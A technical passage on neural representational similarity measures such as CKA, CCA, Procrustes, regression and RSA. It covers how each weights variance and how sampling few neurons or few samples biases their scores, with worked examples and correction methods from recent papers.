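Debiased CKA and cross-validated regression correct the scores of unrelated representations. When two representations are related but not identical, the same difference still affects each measure's score by a different amount, and more samples do not change this. The cause is the weights in the common formula, which are equal for CCA, proportional to variance for regression, and a product of two variances for CKA. The same damage to a representation can therefore lower one score by a third and another by less than one percent.

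### Scrambling one principal component

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive this sensitivity by replacing the coordinates of all samples along the k-th principal component of X with random numbers of the same variance. The resulting representation $\tilde X_k$ matches X along every other component but loses whatever the k-th component encoded.

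The effect on CKA follows in three steps.

1. Each intact component has an overlap of 1 with its counterpart in the other matrix and 0 with every other intact component.
2. The scrambled component is a random list of n numbers. Its overlap with any component of X averages 1/(n − 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 samples, which is small enough to treat as 0.
3. CKA multiplies each overlap by the eigenvalues from both matrices. These are equal here, so each intact component adds $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator and the scrambled one adds nothing.

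Normalized Bures similarity, which equals Procrustes similarity, has the sum of the singular values of $X^\top\tilde X_k$ in its numerator. Each intact component supplies one singular value of size $\lambda_i$, and the scrambled component supplies approximately 0. The denominator is the total variance. The two results are

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

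When one principal component is scrambled, CKA falls by that component's share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and Bures similarity falls by its share of the sum of eigenvalues. Cloos and colleagues scrambled components in recordings from five experiments on monkeys, and the scores closely followed both formulas.

The common formula also covers linear regression and CCA. With ample samples, scrambling component $k$ lowers the regression score by $\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$, the same drop as in Bures similarity. Scrambling any one component lowers the CCA score by $1/p$.

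Take a representation with three components, whose eigenvalues are 10, 3 and 1. They sum to 14, and their squares sum to 110.

| Scrambled component | CKA | Bures similarity, regression | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (eigenvalue 10) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Second (eigenvalue 3) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Third (eigenvalue 1) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

CKA is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, even though one of the three variables that the system encoded is missing. Removing the largest component, as in the first row, lowers CKA more than it lowers Bures similarity. CKA is less sensitive than Bures similarity to components with eigenvalues below $\sum_i\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i$, here 7.9, and more sensitive to components with eigenvalues above it.

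### What the arccosine changes

Procrustes similarity is the cosine of an angle, and many researchers report the angle instead. In the duality paper, Harvey and colleagues describe it as the length of the shortest path between two shapes. Unlike the cosine, it gives a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Cloos and colleagues rescale it to a score between 0 and 1, called angular Procrustes:

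$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS}).$$

The arccosine is very steep near 1. If the scrambled component holds a small share s of the variance, Bures similarity is 1 − s, and the arccosine of 1 − s is about $\sqrt{2s}$, so angular Procrustes falls by about $0.9\sqrt{s}$. Scrambling a component with 1% of the variance lowers Bures similarity by 0.01 and angular Procrustes by 0.09. For a component with 0.01% of the variance, the drops are 0.0001 and 0.009. In the example with three components, scrambling the third lowers angular Procrustes to 0.76, and scrambling the second lowers it to 0.58.

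Applying the arccosine to CKA has a similar effect. A small component's influence on the score becomes roughly proportional to its eigenvalue rather than to the eigenvalue squared, so scrambling the third component gives a score of 0.91 instead of 0.99.

This extra sensitivity affects only the spacing of scores. The arccosine preserves their order, so angular Procrustes and Bures similarity always rank models identically against the same reference. CKA can rank them differently. Suppose that a brain region has one component with eigenvalue 3 and ten with eigenvalue 1. Model A has noise in place of the large component, and model B has noise in place of five small ones. Model A scores higher on Bures similarity (0.77 versus 0.62), while model B scores higher on CKA (0.74 versus 0.53).

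### When the small directions are noise

CCA weighs all components equally, so it performs badly when the small ones contain nothing of interest, even though the same weighting lets it register the loss of a small component in the first example.

Suppose that two representations share 10 directions of variance 1, and that each also has 90 private directions of variance 0.01, which contain independent noise. The shared directions account for 10 of the 10.9 units of variance in each system. With ample samples the scores are

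- CCA: 10/100 = 0.10
- regression and Bures similarity: 10/10.9 = 0.92
- CKA: 10/(10 + 90 · 0.01²) = 0.999

CCA scores two nearly identical systems as having almost nothing in common. With only 1,000 samples, chance correlations among the private directions would raise the score to about 0.18, but it would be no more informative.

The gap between 0.92 and 0.999 illustrates a theorem from Harvey and colleagues' paper on decodable information. The theorem shows that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average disagreement between linear readouts, the quantity behind CKA. The distance can still be large when the disagreement is small if the difference between the two Gram matrices spreads over many directions. Here the difference spreads evenly over 180 directions, 90 from each system, and the Procrustes distance is as large as the theorem allows for this level of disagreement.

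All the scores would be the same if the private directions in each system carried 90 faint but meaningful variables instead of noise. In that case, CCA's 0.10 would fairly summarize how many variables the systems share.

### Truncating, reweighting and penalizing

Three variants of CCA try to discount noise without discarding small signals. All three use variance to tell them apart.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) recommends the 99% threshold on the grounds that many low-variance directions in neural networks are primarily noise. Its example compares a 50-dimensional system A with two 200-dimensional systems, B and C, that both contain A's 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful in C, but CCA with A returns the same 50 perfect correlations for both. Removing low-variance directions first can distinguish B from C, provided the noise has low variance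 and the useful directions have high variance.

When Raghu and colleagues kept only the first 25 directions found by SVCCA in a layer of 512 neurons, the network classified images almost as accurately as before. This supports the view that most directions are dispensable, but it doesn't show that the dispensable ones have the least variance, because SVCCA orders its directions by how well they match a second network.

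Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the directions but averages their correlations unequally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, weight the i-th canonical correlation by

$$\alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the list of sample coordinates along the i-th canonical direction, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the activity of neuron j. They assume that directions accounting for more of a layer's activity matter more. In a synthetic test with shared signal and unshared noise, the plain average fell sharply as the proportion of noise dimensions rose. The weighted average stayed largely stable, and SVCCA came in between. Projection weighting needs the noise to be weaker than the signal, however. If both have the same variance, the weights are about equal and the method gives roughly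 the plain average again.

Kornblith and colleagues show that this method gives exactly the regression score if one squares both the dot products in the weights and the correlations. Without the squares, a direction counts roughly by its standard deviation instead of its variance, so the method falls between CCA and regression. The absolute values also make the score depend on the neuron axes, so a rotation can change it. Swapping the two systems can change it too, because the weights come from only one of them.

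Canonical ridge replaces the sharp cutoff of SVCCA with a gradual one. Its factor λ/(λ + κ) is close to 1 for variances far above the penalty κ, one half at κ, and close to 0 far below it, so κ sets roughly the variance below which a direction is treated as noise. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a related family that runs from CCA to Procrustes rather than from CCA to CKA, because it equalizes the variances only partially and then finds the best rotation.

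The table shows the results of these methods for both examples. The projection-weighted CCA results are for the case where each canonical direction runs along a single neuron. The canonical ridge results use the same κ for both systems and are normalized in the same way as CKA.

| Method | Shared signal, private noise | Third of three components scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.11 | 0.67 |
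| SVCCA, keeping 95% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Canonical ridge, κ = 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Canonical ridge, κ = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Canonical ridge, κ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The recommended 99% threshold removes little of the private noise. Each noise direction has little variance, but together they hold 8% of the total, so SVCCA must keep 80 of the 90 to reach 99%. Lowering the threshold to 90% removes all the noise. In the other example, a 90% threshold removes the scrambled component and produces a perfect score. A percentage of total variance identifies noise poorly because it depends on the number of directions as well as the variance of each.

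Canonical ridge with κ = 0.1 does well on both examples because 0.1 lies between the noise variance of 0.01 and the smallest signal variance of 1. But choosing this κ requires knowing both variances. In real data, the variances of signal and noise may overlap, and then no threshold or penalty separates them. κ is also in units of variance, so doubling all the activity quadruples the variances and weakens the penalty. Comparisons therefore require a common scale.

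Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. Batch normalization rescales each feature, which should not affect CCA, but in Raghu and colleagues' networks it slightly lowered the SVCCA score between a layer and the one before it because it changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

### Regression: variance counts on one side

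A regression score depends on how variance is distributed in the predicted system but not in the predictor. Suppose a brain region has the three components with eigenvalues 10, 3 and 1. A model that contains only the first component explains 71% of the region's variance, and one that contains only the other two explains 29%. With ample noise-free data, a model could have only a millionth of its variance in the first component and still score 0.71. In the reverse direction, the region predicts the first two models perfectly.

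Linear regression from the model to the region measures how much of the region's activity the model can account for, and regression from the region to the model measures the reverse. The first score can be high even if most of the model's features are absent from the region.

Ridge regression partly brings back the predictor's variance. If a component of the predictor has eigenvalue μ and matches a component of the target perfectly, the penalized fit explains a fraction

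$$1-\left(\frac{\kappa}{\mu+\kappa}\right)^2$$

of that component's variance. The fraction is 75% when μ equals κ, and it falls toward 0 for much smaller μ. A model can therefore raise its ridge score just by amplifying features that it already had.

### RSA: distances inherit the weighting

The squared Euclidean distance between samples i and j is a sum over principal components,

$$D_{ij}=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(u_{k,i}-u_{k,j})^2,$$

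where $u_{k,i}$ is the i-th entry of the eigenvector $u_k$. Each component affects the distances in proportion to its eigenvalue. Correlating two RDMs multiplies the contributions from both systems, so the eigenvalue enters twice, as in CKA. For jointly Gaussian data and ample samples, the Pearson correlation between two RDMs of squared Euclidean distances in fact equals linear CKA. If the three components of the first example are Gaussian, this form of RSA therefore also gives 0.99 after scrambling the third and 0.92 after scrambling the second.

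Low-variance dimensions are hard to detect with RSA. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tests single dimensions of object similarity against a full similarity matrix. Statistical power was high for broad categories such as food and animals, which have high variance, but dropped sharply for finer properties such as being fluffy or orange. Isolating each dimension before the test kept detection rates high across the whole range.

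Correlation distance changes the weighting less predictably. Subtracting each pattern's mean over neurons removes the direction of feature space along which all neurons rise and fall together. If this is the first component in the example, eigenvalues 3 and 1 remain, and the smallest component's share of the squared eigenvalues increases from 0.9% to 10%. If all the components are perpendicular to that direction, the subtraction changes nothing.

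Correlation distance then scales every pattern to the same length, which removes differences in overall response strength between samples but does not equalize the components. It also depends on baseline activity, because adding the same pattern to every sample can make all the patterns highly correlated, even though it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

### Should variance count?

Besides their argument from gradient descent, Kornblith and colleagues give empirical reasons for using a measure that is sensitive to scale. Euclidean distances between samples, which depend mainly on the high-variance components, have proved useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. When they compared two networks trained to sort images into ten classes, the high-variance components were also the ones the networks shared. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared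 subspace had roughly 10 dimensions.

The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. They also found that, after a step that rescales each feature, CKA was higher between transformer layers of the same kind than between layers of different kinds. This pattern recurred across networks trained from different random weights. CCA cannot detect any effect of the rescaling, because its scores are identical before and after it.

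The readout interpretation by Harvey and colleagues gives a functional reason for these weightings. If a downstream neuron has to keep its weights small, its best readout of a target amplifies the part of the target along each component in proportion to that component's eigenvalue. Comparing a system with its damaged copy involves two such readouts, so the eigenvalues appear squared. Ridge-type measures combine this penalty on large weights with the penalty on strong activity that leads to CCA. On this view, κ describes the downstream neuron and need not be a guess about noise.

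However, the equivalence holds only for an average over tasks, and it assumes that the target values of different samples are uncorrelated. Real tasks rarely meet this assumption, since two photographs of dogs, for example, usually have the same target value. The average can also hide complete disagreement on a particular task. With the third component scrambled, CKA is 0.99, but the two readouts are unrelated for a target that lies along that component. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula that allows correlated targets, and they suggest comparing networks on fixed sets of targets chosen for the context.

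Low-variance components can carry information that a task needs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Keeping only the top two principal components of the last hidden layer left performance on the easy feature perfect but reduced performance on the hard feature to chance.

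*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. If each feature lay along a single component, scrambling the hard one would lower CKA by at most 0.01, although the network would lose half of what it was trained to do. Changing the distance measure in RSA does not help much. In the 2024 experiments, networks that computed only hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy ones, and the result was qualitatively the same with cosine distance as with Euclidean distance.

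These experiments also weaken one of the arguments for weighting directions by their variance. High-variance components may agree across networks because all the networks learn the same easy features first, regardless of what else they compute. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the easy and hard features, so a feature's variance depends partly on when the network learned it.

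Variance did affect later learning, however. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature as the two features became more predictive. Variance weighting is therefore useful for predicting what a further stage of learning will pick up, but it is a poor way to test whether two networks compute the same functions.

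In brain data too, low variance alone does not show that a direction is noise. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (2025) finds reliable stimulus-related signal well beyond the first few dimensions of brain responses, even though those few hold most of the variance. In monkey recordings, Cloos and colleagues needed at least several principal components to decode all the task information.

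Lampinen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reject ignoring variance as a remedy, because that would introduce another large bias. The output of their simple network depends on only two dimensions of the last hidden layer, and if all dimensions counted equally, the irrelevant ones would together outweigh those two. A similarity score alone cannot distinguish a weak signal from noise, but intervening on an artificial network can provide the evidence needed to do so. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann pushed the activity along the direction of the hard feature, the network's answers about that feature flipped and its answers about the easy one stayed the same, except under extremely large pushes.

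## Theory: how recording few neurons changes the score

The formulas so far treat the columns of a representation matrix as fixed, but in a brain recording the columns are a sample of neurons, just as the rows are a sample of images. Using few images raises the CKA score of unrelated systems, while recording few neurons lowers the score of similar ones. Debiased CKA corrects only the bias from using few images, so two recordings from the same population of neurons can score far below 1, however many images the animals see.

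### Why few neurons lower CKA

Chun and colleagues trace the loss to the denominator of CKA. Suppose that every neuron has variance 1 and that there are enough samples to measure covariances exactly. The numerator of CKA, divided by the numbers of neurons in X and Y, is then the average squared covariance between a neuron of X and a neuron of Y. A random sample of neurons from each system gives the right value for this average, on average.

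The denominator contains the same kind of average within each system, over all pairs of its own neurons. Of the $p_X^2$ pairs in X, $p_X$ match a neuron with itself. The squared covariance is 1 for these pairs, but for two different neurons it averages only $1/\gamma_X$, where $\gamma_X$ is the participation ratio of the whole population over unlimited data. The average over all pairs is therefore

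$$\left(1-\frac{1}{p_X}\right)\frac{1}{\gamma_X}+\frac{1}{p_X}=\frac{1}{\gamma_X}\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p_X}\right),$$

when it should be $1/\gamma_X$. The same happens in Y, and CKA divides by the square root of the product:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}\right]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{p_Y}\right)}}.$$

Two perfectly aligned populations, each with a participation ratio of 300, have an average debiased CKA of 0.40 when 200 neurons are recorded from each. The table gives the average for other cases.

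| Participation ratio of both populations | 50 neurons each | 200 neurons each | 1,000 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

With a participation ratio of 300, reaching a score of 0.95 would take about 5,700 neurons on each side. If one system is an artificial network and the researcher has all of its units, only the brain's factor remains, so the score rises from 0.40 to 0.63.

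The loss depends on the dimensionality of each region, so it can reverse a comparison between regions. Suppose a network has a true CKA of 0.6 with a region whose participation ratio is 300, and 0.5 with one whose participation ratio is 20. With 200 neurons recorded from each region, the expected scores are 0.38 and 0.48, so the network appears to match the second region better.

Unequal variances lower the score further, because the pairs that match a neuron with itself then contribute more. If half of the neurons in each population never respond and the rest have equal variance, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the same as if the experimenter had recorded half as many neurons.

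Ordinary CKA has both biases, and they do not cancel. With 200 samples, 200 neurons and a participation ratio of 300 on each side, it averages about 0.62 for perfectly aligned populations and 0.38 for unrelated ones.

### Why a correct zero is not enough

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA gives near-zero scores for unrelated random matrices. They concluded that it solves the problem of sensitivity to the number of features, and they applied it to brain recordings on that basis. Chun and colleagues object that this conclusion holds only when the true CKA is zero. Recording few neurons multiplies the score by a factor below one, which leaves a score of zero unchanged, so a test on unrelated matrices cannot detect the loss.

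The Gaussian chance formula supports the objection. With the number of neurons fixed, the chance level of ordinary CKA falls to zero as the number of samples grows. The spurious similarity that debiasing removed from the random matrices therefore came from having too few samples.

A shuffled control has the same limitation. It shows the score unrelated systems would get but not the score identical ones would get. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, make this point about recent work that corrects similarity scores by estimating their zero point empirically.

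### Correcting for both kinds of sampling

Debiased CKA leaves out terms in which the same sample appears twice. Chun and colleagues extend this rule to neurons. Let $x_\alpha$ be the column of X that holds the responses of neuron α, treated as a representation with a single feature. The corrected denominator term for X is

$$H_X=\frac{1}{p_X(p_X-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\mathrm{HSIC}_u(x_\alpha,x_\beta),$$

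where $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ is the estimator behind debiased CKA. The numerator needs no new correction, because X and Y have no neurons in common. The corrected score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X,Y)/(p_Xp_Y)}{\sqrt{H_XH_Y}}.$$

If a researcher compares two trials of the same neurons, the numerator also contains pairs that match a neuron with itself, and the correction must leave these out as well.

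The corrected score is a ratio of estimates, so it still has a bias of order 1/n + 1/p. Averaging the three estimates over k independent experiments before dividing reduces this bias by a factor of k. The same averaging does not correct debiased CKA, because its denominator is too large in every experiment. In simulations with perfectly aligned 300-dimensional populations, averaging over 500 draws noticeably changed the corrected score only when there were very few neurons. Xiong and colleagues prove that the bias from dividing cannot be removed entirely, because CKA has no unbiased estimator.

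Corrected scores can exceed 1. Capping them at 1 would bias the average downward, just as rounding negative debiased scores up to 0 biases it upward.

### Tests on macaque recordings

Chun and colleagues tested the correction on recordings from two monkeys that viewed natural images of objects from more than 1,800 categories. Electrode arrays covered three successive stages of visual processing, V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), with 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other. Each electrode measured the spiking of the neurons around it.

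The first test compared the responses of two separate random sets of electrodes, from one region in one animal, to 2,000 images. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were nearly identical because 2,000 images leave little sample bias to remove. Both fell far below 1 when there were few electrodes, but the corrected score stayed close to 1.

The true similarity between the two animals' responses in the same region is unknown. The corrected CKA between them was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, and it changed little with the number of electrodes. The other two scores depended heavily on that number.

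These values serve as a benchmark for artificial networks. Chun and colleagues compared each region with the layers of two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The best layer for IT had a lower CKA than the best layer for V1, but similarity between the animals also fell by about the same factor from V1 to IT. Relative to another monkey's brain, the networks therefore matched all three regions about equally well. The uncorrected scores can't be used for this comparison because, for V4 and IT, they had not levelled off with every electrode in use.

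The bias also affected a comparison of object categories within one region. Here the neurons are the rows and the images of each category are the columns, so having few images lowers the score. A low CKA between two categories suggests that the region separates them. Debiased CKA was well below 1 in V1, but the corrected score was near 1, as expected of a region whose neurons act as simple filters.

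The split-electrode test is strong evidence that the correction works for random subsets of an array. It is weaker evidence for the comparison between animals, because electrodes sit in clusters that may cover different parts of a region in the two brains. Neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, so, as *Contravariance Theory* points out, a biased sample of locations is also a biased sample of functions. Recording more neurons reduces the error from uniform sampling, but under biased sampling the score converges to that of a reweighted representation. Repeating the measurements does not remove this bias. Researchers can weight the neurons to correct for it if they know how likely each kind was to be sampled, but no weighting can recover a kind that the electrodes missed. Electrode placement may therefore explain some of the difference between 0.3 and 1 in IT.

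### The participation ratio is biased too

The size of the loss depends on the participation ratio of the whole population, which a researcher has to estimate from the same limited recording. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate, computed directly from the recorded matrix, follows

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1n+\frac1p+\frac1\gamma .$$

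The formula assumes that all samples evoke responses of similar overall size, that all neurons have similar variance, and that n, p and γ are large. The estimate is always below all three numbers. With 2,000 images and 200 neurons, a participation ratio of 300 is estimated as 113.

This error would undermine a simple correction of CKA. Putting 113 into the formula for debiased CKA gives a predicted score of 0.64 for identical populations, but the actual average is 0.40. The corrected score would be 0.40/0.64 = 0.63, so a researcher would still miss more than a third of the similarity.

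The correction again leaves out repeated samples and neurons. The participation ratio is a quotient of two averages, and the dimensionality paper gives an unbiased estimator for each, though the quotient of these estimators still has a small bias. In simulations with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate recovered 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For the same true value, the formula gives an uncorrected estimate of 29 with 200 samples and 100 neurons.

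On recordings from mouse V1, macaque V4, macaque IT and human IT, the corrected estimate of dimensionality barely changed when the researchers discarded images or recording channels, while the usual estimate fell. They also analyzed Llama 3, a language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. All 4,096 units of a layer were available, so correcting for the number of units as well as the number of sentences made almost no difference. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low. It still rose toward the middle layers and then fell, but it missed finer differences between layers.

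### Which components disappear

The formula for debiased CKA gives the total loss but does not show which parts of a representation are lost. Kang and colleagues study this with random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices. They keep the samples fixed and treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the population's activity. The recorded eigenvectors differ more from the population's when fewer neurons are recorded.

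The simplest case is a population with one strong component, of eigenvalue ℓ, and a background of components with eigenvalue 1. Whether the recording reveals the strong component depends on the ratio q = n/p. If ℓ is above $1+\sqrt q$, the squared dot product between the recorded eigenvector and the true one is

$$\frac{1-q/(\ell-1)^2}{1+q/(\ell-1)}.$$

Below the threshold, it is no larger than for a random direction, about 1/n. The table gives the values for 200 samples.

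| Eigenvalue of the strong component | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | 800 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | about 0 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

This effect is called *eigenvector delocalization*. The weak component still contributes to the recorded activity, but its contribution is spread over many recorded eigenvectors, and no single eigenvector represents it.

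Delocalization blurs the overlaps from which CCA and CKA are computed. Suppose that Y is an artificial network with all its units available. Let $\tilde u_j$ be the population eigenvectors of X, $u_i$ the recorded ones and $v_a$ those of Y. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\langle u_i,v_a\rangle^2=\sum_j Q_{ij}\,\langle\tilde u_j,v_a\rangle^2,\qquad Q_{ij}=\mathbb E\,\langle u_i,\tilde u_j\rangle^2 .$$

Each measured overlap is a weighted average of the true overlaps. Kang and colleagues derive the weights, Q, from the population's eigenvalues, the number of samples and the number of neurons. Their predictions matched the overlaps they measured after subsampling neurons from a layer of ResNet18.

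Recording few neurons lowers CCA and CKA in different ways. It blurs the overlaps and also changes the recorded eigenvalues. In the numerator of CKA, the change in eigenvalues offsets the blurring on average, so the loss comes from the denominator, which agrees with Chun and colleagues. CCA does not weight the overlaps by eigenvalues, so the change in eigenvalues cannot offset the blurring.

As a result, recording few neurons can change which of two models scores higher. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain with 200 samples, 30 recorded neurons and eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, where i is the rank of the component. Model 1 matched the brain mainly on its first three components and model 2 mainly on the next three. Model 2 had the higher true SVCCA score, computed from the top ten components, but the components it matched were weaker and delocalized more, so model 1 scored higher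 on the recorded neurons. Debiased CKA is safer for ranking models. When all the models are fully observed and compared with the same recording, the brain's factor lowers every score by the same proportion, which preserves their order on average.

### Recovering the population's overlaps

Kang and colleagues also try to reverse the blurring, in three steps.

1. Assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, $i^{-1-\delta}$, and find the δ that best explains the recorded eigenvalues.
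2. Calculate Q from this spectrum and the numbers of samples and neurons.
3. Search for true overlaps between 0 and 1 that, after blurring by Q, come closest to the measured ones.

The procedure recovers only the leading components, because the recording contains too little information about the delocalized ones. This is usually enough for CKA and for CCA on the top components, which depend mostly on the leading ones. In simulations with two identical populations, the procedure inferred a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. Kang and colleagues also compared 20 of the 103 neurons in a recording from V2, another visual area, with various models. The inferred similarity was consistently higher than the measured one, but the true similarity is unknown, so the higher estimates may not be more accurate.

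If the power law is wrong, Q is also wrong. The procedure underestimates delocalization and corrects too little when the weak components carry more variance than the fitted curve implies. If they carry less, it corrects too much and treats real differences between brain and model as effects of sampling.

Over 200 samples, eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-1}$ have a participation ratio of 21, and eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-1.5}$ have one of 5. If a fully observed model scores 0.50 against 20 recorded neurons, the formula for debiased CKA gives a true CKA of 0.71 under the first spectrum and 0.55 under the second. Kang and colleagues suggest broken power laws for regions with several functional groups of neurons. They also assume that averaging over repeated trials has removed most of the measurement noise.

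The correction by Chun and colleagues is the better choice for CKA because it requires no assumption about the spectrum, but it does not apply to CCA.

For linear regression, the effect depends on the direction of prediction. If the regression predicts neurons from a fully observed model, it fits each recorded neuron separately, so a random sample of neurons gives about the same average share of explained variance as the whole population. If it predicts the model from neurons, the unrecorded neurons are missing from the predictors, so the score falls.

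### Distances from neurons and from voxels

RSA starts from distances, which are easier to estimate from few neurons. The squared Euclidean distance between two response patterns, divided by the number of neurons, is an average of squared differences across neurons. *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* (Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, 2024) compares estimating this distance to estimating a country's average height from a random sample. The estimated distance is correct on average, and in the paper's simulations 50 randomly chosen neurons gave an RDM that correlated well with the true one.

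Even an unbiased RDM gives a biased RSA score, because random errors increase the spread of the distances, and a correlation is divided by that spread. For Gaussian data and many samples, the Pearson correlation between RDMs of squared distances equals linear CKA, so recording few neurons lowers it in the same way. With 50 neurons, the average correlation with the true RDM would be 0.92 if the participation ratio were 10, but only 0.38 if it were 300.

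Voxels in functional brain imaging (fMRI) pose a different problem, because each one pools tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte model a voxel as a weighted sum of neurons with independent random weights w. For two population responses x and y, the expected squared difference in one voxel is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\mathbb E[w]^2\Big(\sum_j x_j-\sum_j y_j\Big)^2 .$$

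The first term is the true squared distance up to a constant. The second depends only on the difference in total activity, and it dominates because voxel weights are never negative. If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean and each voxel pools 10,000 neurons, differences that leave total activity unchanged shrink to 1% of their proper size relative to differences in total activity, however many voxels are measured.

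Subtracting from each measured pattern its mean over voxels removes the distortion exactly, on average. This is equivalent to subtracting from each neuron's weights their mean over voxels, which makes the average weight zero and eliminates the second term. Correlation distance includes this step, which may explain why RDMs computed with it have been similar in human fMRI and monkey recordings. Correlation distance also scales all patterns to the same length, and in the simulations this made the RDMs less accurate than those computed with squared Euclidean distance after subtracting the mean.

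However, real voxels pool neighbouring neurons, so their weights are not independent. In V1, neurons that prefer different orientations lie close together, while neurons that respond to different parts of the image lie farther apart. Pooling therefore cancels more information about orientation than about location, and subtracting the mean does not restore it.

### Procrustes similarity and the number of samples

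Procrustes similarity requires more samples when more neurons are recorded, because with many neurons and few samples the best rotation can fit chance patterns in the data. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, prove bounds on the resulting error in the squared Procrustes distance divided by the number of neurons. For $p$ neurons and $n$ samples, the error is at most proportional to $p/\sqrt n$ and, in the worst case, at least proportional to $\sqrt{p/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of neurons may therefore require two to four times as many samples to keep the same error, and halving the error requires four times as many under either bound.

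They also propose an estimator that lets the researcher set a limit on the bias by accepting more variance. The sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix is difficult to estimate. Unbiased estimates exist for sums of even powers of the singular values, so the method approximates the plain sum with a weighted combination of those sums.

Pospisil and colleagues tested the new estimator on recordings of mouse V1 during 2,800 natural images, using groups of 40 neurons and 400 images at a time. To set the true similarity to 0, they compared the responses of groups to different images. The standard estimate was too high, and the new one was correct. To set the true similarity to 1, they compared the responses of the same neurons to two presentations of the same images. In this case the new estimator was more biased than the standard one, and its confidence intervals covered almost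 the whole range from 0 to 1.

With all the images, the similarity between two separate groups of 40 neurons from the same recording was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. In the macaque test, two sets of electrodes from one region had a corrected CKA near 1. These results are compatible because Pospisil and colleagues estimate the similarity of the 80 particular neurons they analyzed, whereas Chun and colleagues estimate the similarity of the populations the electrodes sampled. Two small random groups from one population will differ even with perfect measurements.

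### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues avoid the quotient in CKA altogether. Their centered kernel distance is the distance between two centered Gram matrices, each divided by its number of neurons, instead of the cosine of the angle between them. In the notation of the corrected CKA, the estimate of its square is

$$H_X+H_Y-\frac{2\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X,Y)}{p_Xp_Y},$$

which is unbiased when both samples and neurons are random draws. If D is the true distance and

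$$\varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{p_X}+\frac1{p_Y},$$

the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times $D^2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$. The dimension of the space of inputs does not appear in this rate, so natural images need not require more data than simple stimuli.

The bound shows when more images stop helping. With 10,000 images and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.0201. Doubling the images lowers it only to 0.02005, while doubling the neurons in both systems lowers it to 0.0101. The constant is too loose to give error bars, and Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the variance by resampling images and neurons together. That method is unreliable when the true distance is near zero. Unlike CKA, the distance also depends on the overall scale of activity, so researchers must put the two systems on a common scale before comparing them.

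## Theory: measurement noise in the distances that RSA compares

Squared distances measured from a random subset of neurons are correct on average only if the recorded responses contain no noise. Real responses to a stimulus vary between presentations. This variation makes the measured distances too large, and if it differs across stimuli, it can create structure in an RDM that the brain region does not have.

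### Why noise inflates every squared distance

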